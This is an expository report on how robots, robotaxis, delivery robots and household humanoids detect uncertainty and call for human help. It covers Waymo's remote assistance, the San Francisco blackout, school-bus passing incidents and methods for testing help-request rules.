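If people step in only after something goes wrong, the new data contain many recoveries, and the policy may learn to recover when nothing has gone wrong. For example, it might open the gripper and grasp again while holding a bowl securely.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, measured this effect at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In one condition, an operator watched the robot and stepped in when a mistake happened or seemed likely. In the other, a headset showed the robot's planned path, so the operator could step in before the mistake. The researchers used HG-DAgger to train policies on each kind of correction and examined 120 successful runs per condition. Policies trained on the late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for those trained on the early ones.

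In a comparison on four tasks, early corrections led to a higher success rate than late ones on two tasks, the same rate on one and a lower rate on one. A mixture of both produced the highest rate on all four, which suggests that a policy needs some examples of recovery. Each policy learned from only five correction episodes and had 25 test runs per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

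Another problem with robot-gated correction is that if people look only when an alarm sounds, silent failures produce no corrections, and the policy keeps making the same mistakes. In the 100 bowl runs, the detector caught 24 of 30 failures. If retraining on the corrections prevented 18 of those 24 failures and none of the 6 silent ones, the policy would fail 12 times in 100 runs, and the detector would catch 6 of those failures. Its detection rate would drop from 80% to 50%, even though the detector hadn't changed.

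The remedy is to have people check some runs without alarms as well. If they check only a small share, each of those checks should count for more. After each piece of human feedback, Zhao and colleagues adjust a threshold $q$ much as Jadhav and colleagues do, but they divide the step by $p$, the probability of getting feedback at that moment:

$$q \leftarrow q + \frac{\gamma}{p}\,(\text{err}-\alpha).$$

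Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, and err is 1 if the person's action fell outside the range the robot predicted and 0 otherwise. At the same step size $\gamma$, a check that had a 10% chance of happening produces an update ten times as large as one that was certain to happen.

This keeps the long-run error rate close to the target, but the large steps can make the threshold swing widely. It also doesn't work for moments people never check, because then $p$ is zero.

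### Recalibrating after the policy changes

A retrained policy may need a new alarm threshold even if it performs better. It may move at a different speed, hesitate at different moments and fail in different ways. If the detector uses the policy's activations, the same values may also represent something different after retraining. Engineers can't determine from the old calibration runs whether the old threshold still works. They can feed images from those runs through the new policy to get new scores, but the recorded successes and failures resulted from the old policy's movements.

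Human demonstrations aren't a good substitute either. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that calibrating STAC, the detector that compares successive plans, on the demonstrations used to train the policy caused significantly more false alarms than calibrating it on the policy's own successful runs. The researchers usually used 50 of those runs per simulated task, after removing successes with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter.

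Some systems test each new policy before relying on their alarms. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes software that supervises interchangeable policies and steps in when one seems stuck. To learn how long a policy can pause and still succeed, the software runs it alone 15 times on each of 65 simulated tasks, 975 runs in all. It then waits longer for a cautious policy than for a fast one before treating the policy as stuck.

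Other systems recalibrate as they work. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system for supervising several robots. After each round of work, it updates the policy and its detectors together. It labels the moments before each human intervention as failures and retrains the failure detector on the latest failures. A second detector, which flags unfamiliar scenes, becomes more tolerant on tasks where people step in less often.

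That second adjustment reduces needless requests only if fewer interventions mean fewer failures. If people have stopped responding to alarms, the system will raise fewer of them while the robot is still failing. People watch every run in Sirius-Fleet's first round because it has no trained detectors yet. A similar period of full supervision after a major policy update would show which failures the old alarms now miss.

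## How robotaxis call remote assistance

A robotaxi has no driver to correct it. When its software has low confidence in a decision, the car has to request help from a remote operator, who may be in another country. If it stops to wait for the answer, it may block a junction.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the company's robotaxis get help from remote agents. When a car comes to roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern, for example, it sends an agent a specific question, such as which lane the cones close. The agent can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras and see a 3D picture of what the software has detected. Usually the agent just supplies information, but in harder cases they can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider.

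Seven companies gave more details in letters to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, among them *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo wrote that its agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving or waiting on its own, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. It can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

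Motional's cars typically stop first, then send a remote agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan to approve or change. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's self-driving trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

None of the letters explains how the software detects uncertainty. They give no failure score, threshold, or estimate of how often a vehicle should have requested help but didn't. Waymo's rule must be fairly cautious, since its cars may request help even when the software "can confidently proceed".

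### Calls that don't start with the driving software

Passengers can also start a session. Tesla's remote operators talk to riders who ask for help, and Waymo's support staff contact riders when a trip is interrupted. Sometimes there is no driving problem. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who was riding home from a party in Los Angeles when firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

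Police may need to move a robotaxi. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, an officer got into a Waymo car after about 30 seconds. With help from Waymo staff, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the self-driving system and drive the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Crashes alert staff automatically. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that after a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

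Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote in its letter that staff give guidance only when a car requests it, although the company monitors its cars and staff could in principle notice a problem before the car does. Waymo's agents wait in a pool, answer one request and return to the pool, rather than watching particular cars. Tesla's operators connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it.

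A measure of how well a car recognises its own limits should therefore count only the requests that its driving software starts. Even some requests from the car have little to do with driving, since Waymo's agents also check whether a car is clean or occupied.

### What remote staff can do

The table combines information from the letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation. The delay is the time a message takes to travel one way and excludes the time a person needs to think.

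| Company | What staff can do | Direct control of movement | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest lanes and paths | A 2 mph tool for clearing a fast road, never used outside training | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None | 333 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, reboot systems | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
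| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another | None | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | None | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | None | Not given |

Tesla's operators can take control only after the car has stopped and other remedies have failed. Driving remotely lets them free a blocked car without waiting for someone to reach it, but it makes the connection more important. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time.

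Markey's office also worries about delays in remote advice, though it acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay must be to become dangerous. When a car has stopped and needs advice about traffic cones, the few seconds the agent spends looking at the scene matter more than a network delay of a tenth of a second.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half its agents work in the Philippines and must hold a driving licence recognised there, not a US one. Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and leaves collisions and dealings with police to a team in the United States.

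Markey's investigation did not cover Chinese operators. Waymo says in its letter that some US and Chinese competitors use remote driving, but a competitor's description is weak evidence of how those companies' cars request help. The other available claim, that Chinese companies have more than ten cars per remote supervisor, is weaker still, because it comes from a reader's comment below *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) that repeats what a webinar attendee said. Even if this is right, watching that many cars is a different job from answering questions from a pool.

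### How often the cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Waymo argued that the raw number is "not material", because cars resolve most requests themselves, and that publishing it would help competitors. It did say that requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies don't measure them in the same way. Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

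Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' requests for remote assistance in 2022, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but Motional gave no totals, so it's unclear whether they make more or fewer requests overall.

Companies could make their remote assistance figures comparable by adopting a common definition and reporting separately how many requests their cars send, how many a person answers, and how many answers change what the car does. Otherwise, a company whose cars send many routine confirmations would look worse than one whose cars proceed despite uncertainty.

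Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex city traffic. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, thinks the public was wrong to treat Cruise's reliance on people as a scandal, because other companies also rely on them.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. This ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help, because a few agents can answer many short requests. If agents spent half their time on requests and each took 30 seconds, 70 agents on duty around the clock could answer about 700,000 a week. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, so that would allow one answered request every 6 miles.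 The real rate may be far lower.

The fleet has grown since then. A November recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In September, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The larger fleet would have 64 vehicles for each of February's 70 agents, but that ratio holds only if Waymo has hired no more agents since.

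### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

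In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first traffic signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at junctions with no working signals, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall its cars.

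The vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those 11 hours. This figure includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the requests. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move. That Saturday, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The software could therefore usually handle the junctions, but there were too few people to answer its requests for confirmation.

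Remote agents can quickly fall behind when many cars ask for help at once. In a hypothetical fleet, 800 cars each reach a dark traffic signal after every five minutes of driving and always ask for confirmation. Twenty agents who take 15 seconds per answer can handle 80 requests a minute, but the cars would send 160 a minute if they never had to wait. The queue grows until each car waits five minutes for every five minutes it drives. Each car then asks once every ten minutes, which reduces the total to the 80 requests a minute that the agents can handle, but leaves 400 cars standing at junctions at any moment. If the cars asked at only every second dark signal, the agents could just about keep up.

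The rule described earlier for weighing a request against the burden it creates treated that burden as fixed. When a fleet shares remote assistants, each request also delays other cars, and the burden grows most when many cars request confirmation for the same reason at once. Testing a confirmation rule on one car, or during a small outage, would not reveal this problem.

Waymo made two main changes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it needs to request help less often. This is a sensible remedy because the requests have the same cause, and one person can identify it for all the cars. The company also gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner.

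During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that asks for help less often must understand those signals by itself. One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, though that fault may be unrelated to the blackout update.

A blackout marker helps only with blackouts, but other events can also affect many cars at once. As Waymo expands, its cars keep meeting unexpected situations that they have no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Koopman argues that companies need a way to bring in extra remote staff quickly, and that they may need more staff if cars ask for help more readily. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), he said that an earthquake would have been a more serious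 problem than the outage. He and Missy Cummings, another specialist in the field, called for additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size.

### Cars that didn't ask

Blocked streets are a visible result of robotaxis asking for help too often, but Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car didn't detect that it should ask.

In the best-known case, in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who became trapped underneath. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car out of traffic, as it would after a minor crash, dragging the woman along. Koopman points out that the car did not wait for remote help before moving. Waiting would have had little downside, and the movement caused serious further injury.

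Waymo says in its letter that its cars will pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed the collision. Pulling over is reasonable after most crashes, but it is safe only if the software can tell that nobody is under the car. In Santa Monica, the car stayed in its lane until the agent gave it directions.

Passing a stopped school bus is a different kind of silent failure. In Texas, drivers must stop for a bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

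NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they were blocking it. Police issued 12 citations, and no collisions occurred. Waymo updated the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

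A system that flags unfamiliar scenes would probably have missed this mistake, because the cars had detected the bus and started to yield before moving for the wrong reason.

Two recalls in 2026 involved failures at other stages. In April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The software had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this fault. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely.

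In the other recall, the cars often didn't recognise the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo improved the software and the advance information about planned roadworks. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has already entered a construction zone. A car that hasn't detected the zone can't request that help, so the software or the staff must detect the mistake some other way.

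Neither report mentions a help request from the cars involved. The June remedy did not end the problem. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo issued the recall over manual traffic control along with another over closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault and that it was still developing a remedy.

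### When the agent is wrong

On 12 January 2026, after Waymo had updated its software for school buses, one of its empty cars stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus and that there was no crash.

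The car was right to stop, and it sent remote assistance a clear question at a good moment, but the request made things worse. If nobody had answered, the car might have stayed where it was.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation because the agent was in Michigan. A delay also seems unlikely, because even images a second old should have shown the stop arms, which were still out when the car moved.

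The incident also shows the limits of the companies' assurance that their vehicles can reject bad advice. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but rejecting a wrong answer about what a signal means is much harder, because the car asked for help when it couldn't interpret the signal itself. Koopman describes a similar case in San Francisco, where a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a vehicle that had right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt.

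Koopman concludes that anyone whose input can directly cause a crash is in some sense a driver, whatever the company calls them. Waymo replies that its agents only give advice and that the software does all the driving. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that Waymo's practices matched the industry's definition of remote assistance. The agents don't steer, as Waymo says, but in both incidents the agent's answer determined whether the car proceeded, so for safety purposes such an answer needs as much care as a driver's decision.

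The software could take that care by accepting a "yes", which keeps the car behind the school bus, from one agent but requiring a second agent to confirm a "no", which lets it pass. A car that wrongly waits loses a minute or so, but one that wrongly passes could kill a child. The second check would add requests, though only in a rare situation.

Agents also need time to understand a scene. Koopman estimates that a person called into a chaotic one may need 45 seconds or a minute. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, and they typically answer in seconds. Quick answers keep the queue short but leave less time to notice a school bus's stop arm. After a mistake, Waymo withdraws an agent's certification until they have retrained, which may prevent that agent from repeating it.

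In a later incident, on 25 March, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had stopped for students, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* roughly estimates Waymo's rate of school-bus violations at perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Repeated incidents after a fix suggest that the August update was not the only cause.

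### What companies must report

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. The main guidance is a voluntary 2023 best practice from an industry consortium. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Zoox says its reports would mention remote staff if they had played a role. Zoox also has training and reporting duties under a federal exemption for its vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate the industry's practices.

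California comes closer to counting requests. Its Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report "stoppage events", defined as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo objects that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed the help. Waymo normally treats its stoppage data as confidential but made an exception for the blackout.

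The two-minute minimum works for tracking blocked streets, but it leaves out most requests, since agents usually answer within seconds. The resulting data therefore can't be used to measure how often cars depend on people. A wrong answer that takes ten seconds and causes no crash currently counts as neither a stoppage event nor a crash. Publishing only the number of requests might lead companies to make their cars ask less often than they should. Regulators could instead ask for a sample of answered requests that has been checked against the recordings, along with the share of answers that were wrong.

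## How delivery robots and other commercial robots call for help

A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop and wait, so asking for help is less risky for it than for a robotaxi in traffic. Starship's small wheeled robots, which carry food and groceries, have relied on this from the start. In the company's early days, one of its advisers said on Robohub that the robots could stop within 30 cm and wait while staff in a control centre fixed a problem remotely.

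Road crossings are the main exception. A robot can wait safely at the kerb, but stopping halfway across is dangerous, so it needs any help before it sets off. To limit the risk, Starship maps its delivery areas in advance and has its robots cross only at chosen places, according to its *Robots and road users* (2022). The robots' sensors detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in 6.7 seconds. In that time, a robot at walking pace would travel about 9 metres, which is enough to cross two ordinary lanes but not a much wider road.

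At the crossing, the robot relies on its own assessment. Starship's *What can we help you with?* states, "If in doubt, the robot will not cross," but doesn't explain how the software measures doubt or how long a robot waits before it calls someone. The rule can also leave a robot and a driver waiting for each other. Starship tells drivers that if they stop at a zebra crossing to let the robot go first, it will probably stay put because it detects the car. If the driver keeps waiting too, a remote assistant could resolve the standoff in seconds.

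### What "99% autonomous" could mean

Starship's undated web page *7 million deliveries and counting* says its robots are over 99% autonomous, with remote assistants on standby. *Leading the world in autonomous delivery*, another undated Starship page, written after the eight millionth delivery, gives the figure as 99% and adds that the fleet makes 125,000 road crossings a day. Neither page defines its autonomy figure.

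The two readings of "99%" imply very different amounts of human work. Jaimin (2026), in *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, put the fleet at 3,000 robots in June. If people helped with 1% of the crossings and spent 15 seconds on each, they would work about 5 hours a day in total. If they helped for 1% of the time that the robots were out, and each robot worked ten hours a day, they would work 300 hours a day. Approving every crossing would take about 520 hours a day, so the second reading implies more than half as much human work as always asking for help at the kerb.

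Serve Robotics, a competitor, had 812 robots out on an average day, according to the same essay. Neither company discloses how often a remote person has to step in. But Serve's annual report for 2024, available through CapEdge, warns investors about errors caused by "human supervisors, network connectivity or automation", any of which can make a request for help go wrong.

### From full-time pilots to occasional help

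Coco Robotics started with much more human control. In April 2025, *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) described pilots who monitored the robots' cameras and took over in places such as busy intersections and construction zones. A pilot who is already watching can notice a problem that the software has missed.

Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots* compares Coco's operators, who each look after several robots, to air traffic controllers who step in only for unusual cases, and explains that this lowers the labour cost of each delivery. But it also means nobody is watching when most problems begin, so the software has to detect them.

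In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) announced its Coco 2 model as a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". The robot can also use streets and bike lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 mph (Jones, 2026). Sacra puts the time needed to hand over control at under 300 milliseconds. At top speed, the robot travels up to 1.7 metres in that time, and another 29 metres if the operator then needs five seconds to understand the scene. A robot on the street therefore has to slow down or pull over by itself before it asks for help.

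The same week, a Coco robot ran into a garden in East Hollywood and kept going, according to a local television report cited in Robotics 24/7's *Coco Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries*. The homeowner, Kaiya Reel, said it caught her fence in its wheel, uprooted plants and "just drove away with the fence attached to it". Coco had not commented when the story came out, and the report doesn't establish whether software or a pilot was driving.

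If it was the software, the case shows the limits of calling for help after a period without movement. This is a common trigger that many robots could use, and it resembles the fixed rules in the CSIRO study of the Spot robot. A robot dragging a fence is still moving, and the path ahead of it may be clear. It would need another signal, such as motors working unusually hard for the speed, or a camera that covers its own wheels.

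Blocked paths are easier to detect but can be harder to fix. Feller (2023) reported that cracked pavements, overgrown bushes and parked cars kept delivery robots out of a key neighbourhood in a Pittsburgh pilot. A remote assistant can suggest another route but can't remove an obstacle, so if there is no other route, someone has to be there in person.

### Asking passers-by

People often help stuck robots without being asked. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) cites field studies in which passers-by cleared snow in front of a delivery robot or gave it a gentle push. From 177 TikTok videos, Yu and colleagues picked three common situations in which a robot needs help: people are in its way, it can't press the button at a traffic light, or it is stuck.

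They then had 24 people meet a delivery robot in virtual reality and tested three ways for it to ask for help. In the first, the robot made a spoken request, such as "Please push me out of this spot", and gave a reason. In the second, it showed a sad face. In the third, it projected a game onto the ground. When the robot was stuck, Pac-Man ghosts appeared in the direction it needed to go, and the person chased them by pushing the robot.

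Participants helped in 209 of 216 cases, so refusals were too rare to show which method worked best, but their ratings of the methods differed more. Speech was the clearest, but 16 of the 24 participants described it as rude or impolite, and some felt ordered about. People were more willing to help when the robot used the game than when it asked aloud, and the difference was clearest when they had to push the robot. The game also confused people, and two mistook the projections for advertisements. People could tell from the sad face that the robot needed help, but often not what kind.

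Participants may have disliked the speech partly because of its wording. "Please let me pass", followed by "I am going to be late", gives a stranger little reason to care, and a gentler sentence might have worked better. The participants were also volunteers with nowhere else to be, and each met the robot only a few times. Four said they might stop helping a talking robot they met every day. Four said they would help again if it used the games, but people could also tire of a game on their daily walk to work.

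Starship ran a less controlled test on real streets. Its staff made robots appear stuck and hid in nearby restaurants and offices to watch, according to Warehouse Automation's *Who Comes to the Rescue of Stranded Robots?* People helped more often when the robot audibly signaled for help. Even so, the model in use at the time spoke phrases such as "Hello, here's your delivery" but didn't call for help. Yu and colleagues' results suggest one reason to hesitate, since a robot that sounds rude could lose the public goodwill it depends on.

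A robot can thank people who help it. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), people acted as robots and tried to get help from pedestrians without words. One played a joyful tune after getting help, and the helper said the tune made him feel he had done the right thing.

Robots can ask passers-by for help with small, safe jobs, such as pressing a crossing button or freeing a wheel on the pavement, but passers-by have no training and no duty to respond. A robot stuck in the road should call its staff rather than ask anyone to step into traffic. Even after someone presses a crossing button, the robot has to check the traffic itself.

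### Picking arms in warehouses

A warehouse arm that moves goods between bins has an easier problem, because most failed grasps waste only a few seconds and simple sensors can detect them. The air pressure inside a suction cup drops when the cup seals against a box and rises again if the box falls off. A scale under the second bin shows whether the item arrived and whether another came with it.

The arm can therefore try first and ask later. Suppose an attempt takes 4 seconds and works 60% of the time. Retrying until it works takes an average of

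$$\frac{4}{0.6}\approx 6.7 \text{ seconds}.$$

Suppose also that a remote worker needs 15 seconds to open the image and mark a grasp point, and that the next attempt then works 90% of the time. Asking takes $(15+4)/0.9\approx 21$ seconds per item, so the arm should retry. Retrying would take equally long if each attempt had about a 19% chance of success, since $4/0.19\approx 21$, so the arm should ask only when its chance falls below that. Counting the worker's wages would lower this threshold.

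An item that has already slipped several times, such as a net bag of oranges that no suction cup can seal against, may well be below the threshold. But Telrandhe and Sharma's tests showed that a few failures in a row don't prove this. The arm can put the item aside and work on the next one while it waits for an answer.

These sensors miss some errors. A crushed box weighs the same as an intact one, and the wrong shampoo may weigh the same as the right one. A barcode scanner can catch the wrong shampoo, but the crushed box may go unnoticed until the customer opens the parcel.

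### Robots at home

Laundry folding tolerates delays about as well as warehouse picking does, since a shirt can wait on the table until help comes. Weave Robotics' stationary Isaac 0, which costs about $8,000, was shipping in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026. It folds common garments in 30 to 90 minutes, and remote specialists step in when it gets stuck, according to Jungco (2026), in *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. A correction takes 5 to 10 seconds, New Atlas reports, and the specialist sees only what the robot's head and wrist cameras show. Even a dozen corrections would take two minutes at most.

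NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X, can attempt many more chores, so it has many more ways to fail. 1X's *NEO* describes it as autonomous "by default". If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session for a 1X employee to guide it remotely. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the operators wear virtual reality headsets and that NEO does not pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners choose the hours when an operator may take control and can put rooms off limits. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that owners can end a session at any time and that the robot's ears glow blue while someone else is in control.

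Under this arrangement, the owner has to recognise what the robot can't do. This protects privacy, because the robot can't give a stranger access to its cameras just because its software is uncertain. But it works only if owners know the robot's limits, and OODA Loop notes that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. It also doesn't help when a chore that usually goes well fails. If the bowl catches on the microwave door outside the operator's hours, NEO has to leave everything in a safe state and wait, or ask whoever is at home.

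Better touch sensing could prevent some of these requests. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports that NEO's new hand can sense when a grape is about to slip and support it from below instead of squeezing harder. The article also cites a *Wired* interview revealing that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the demonstration's movements, so the hand's sensing is better established than NEO's ability to act on it on its own.

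It is still unclear how much NEO does alone in late 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in February that an operator had controlled the robot for every task in an earlier trial by a Wall Street Journal reporter. In April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) announced that the first robots off the production line were going to 1X's own staff. The company planned to reach private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On 25 October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as a robot controlled by an operator wearing a headset.

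Weave's planned mobile robot, Isaac 1, will work alone by default and let a remote operator step in for tasks beyond its abilities. Noqta reports that the company has not fully disclosed how operators get access.

### Fitting the rule to the robot

| Robot and situation | Cost of a typical failure | What reveals it | Can it wait? | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking arm | Seconds | Suction and weight | Yes | Retry, then ask for a grasp point |
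| Laundry robot | A refolded shirt | Cameras | Yes | Ask when stuck |
| Delivery robot on a pavement | A late meal, sometimes a fence | Lack of movement, but not dragging | Usually | Stop, look for a way round, then ask |
| Delivery robot at a road | A collision | Often nothing until too late | Only at the kerb | Stay at the kerb and ask if in doubt |
| Household humanoid | From a towel to a fire | Depends on the chore | Depends on the chore | Set a rule for each step |

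The expected-cost rule sets how much risk a robot should accept before asking for help, but it doesn't help when the sensors give no warning. A picking arm can wait for evidence of failure because the evidence arrives quickly and the failure does little harm. A robot about to enter a road can't wait, so its designers have to make it ask based on its location, or whenever it is at all uncertain before leaving the kerb.

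Whether a robot can safely wait for help also depends on where it stops. A delivery robot that stops on a wide pavement harms nobody, but one that stops on a kerb ramp may block someone in a wheelchair. It should reverse a few metres to where it can wait safely before it calls anyone.

Scheduled sessions are a reasonable way for NEO to handle unfamiliar chores, but dangerous steps within familiar chores need a separate rule. For example, the owner could confirm by phone what is in the microwave before the robot starts it.

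## Testing whether the robot asks at the right times

Before a robot goes into people's kitchens, whoever approves its rules for asking for help has to test the policy, the detector, the threshold and the response to an alarm together. A detector's published accuracy isn't enough, because it comes from other tasks and usually from recordings in which nobody acted on the alarms.

### A test procedure

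The approver first writes down the tasks, rooms, lighting, wordings and time limits, and defines failure and harm. The list should include many scenes where the robot needs no help, or the test will reveal few needless requests. The developer then freezes the software, including the alarm threshold, before seeing the test scenes.

The test must include some whole tasks that were not used to develop the detector or set its threshold. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set several detectors in simulation to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new runs of familiar tasks, a detector that measures how long the arm has stayed in place had a false-alarm rate of about 7%. On held-out tasks, a detector modelled on *SAFE* had a rate of 26.5%.

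The robot then attempts every scene twice from the same start, once alone and once with help available. *Body and Soul* reports this comparison for 200 simulated kitchen scenes, with a vision-language model as the helper.

| | Succeeded with help | Failed with help |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded alone (115) | 104 | 11 |
| Failed alone (85) | 37 | 48 |

Success rose from 57.5% to 70.5%, although 11 scenes that had gone well alone now failed. If $b$ is the success rate alone, $r$ the share of successes kept and $s$ the share of failures rescued, the success rate with help is

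$$S = br + (1-b)s.$$

Here $r$ is 90.4% and $s$ is 43.5%. At the same rates, a better policy that succeeds 95% of the time alone would drop to about 88%, and the helper would have to preserve nearly 98% of its successes to keep it at 95%. Some outcomes also change by chance, as Keller and colleagues found in repeated runs, so the approver should run the robot alone a second time to see how many change without help.

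Researchers should report the success rate, the help rate, the early detection rate and the harm done, all from the same runs, because any one of these is easy to improve at the expense of the others. A robot may succeed often by always asking for help, or avoid needless requests by never asking. A detector can catch every failure early by raising an alarm at the start of every run, and a robot can avoid breaking anything by not moving.

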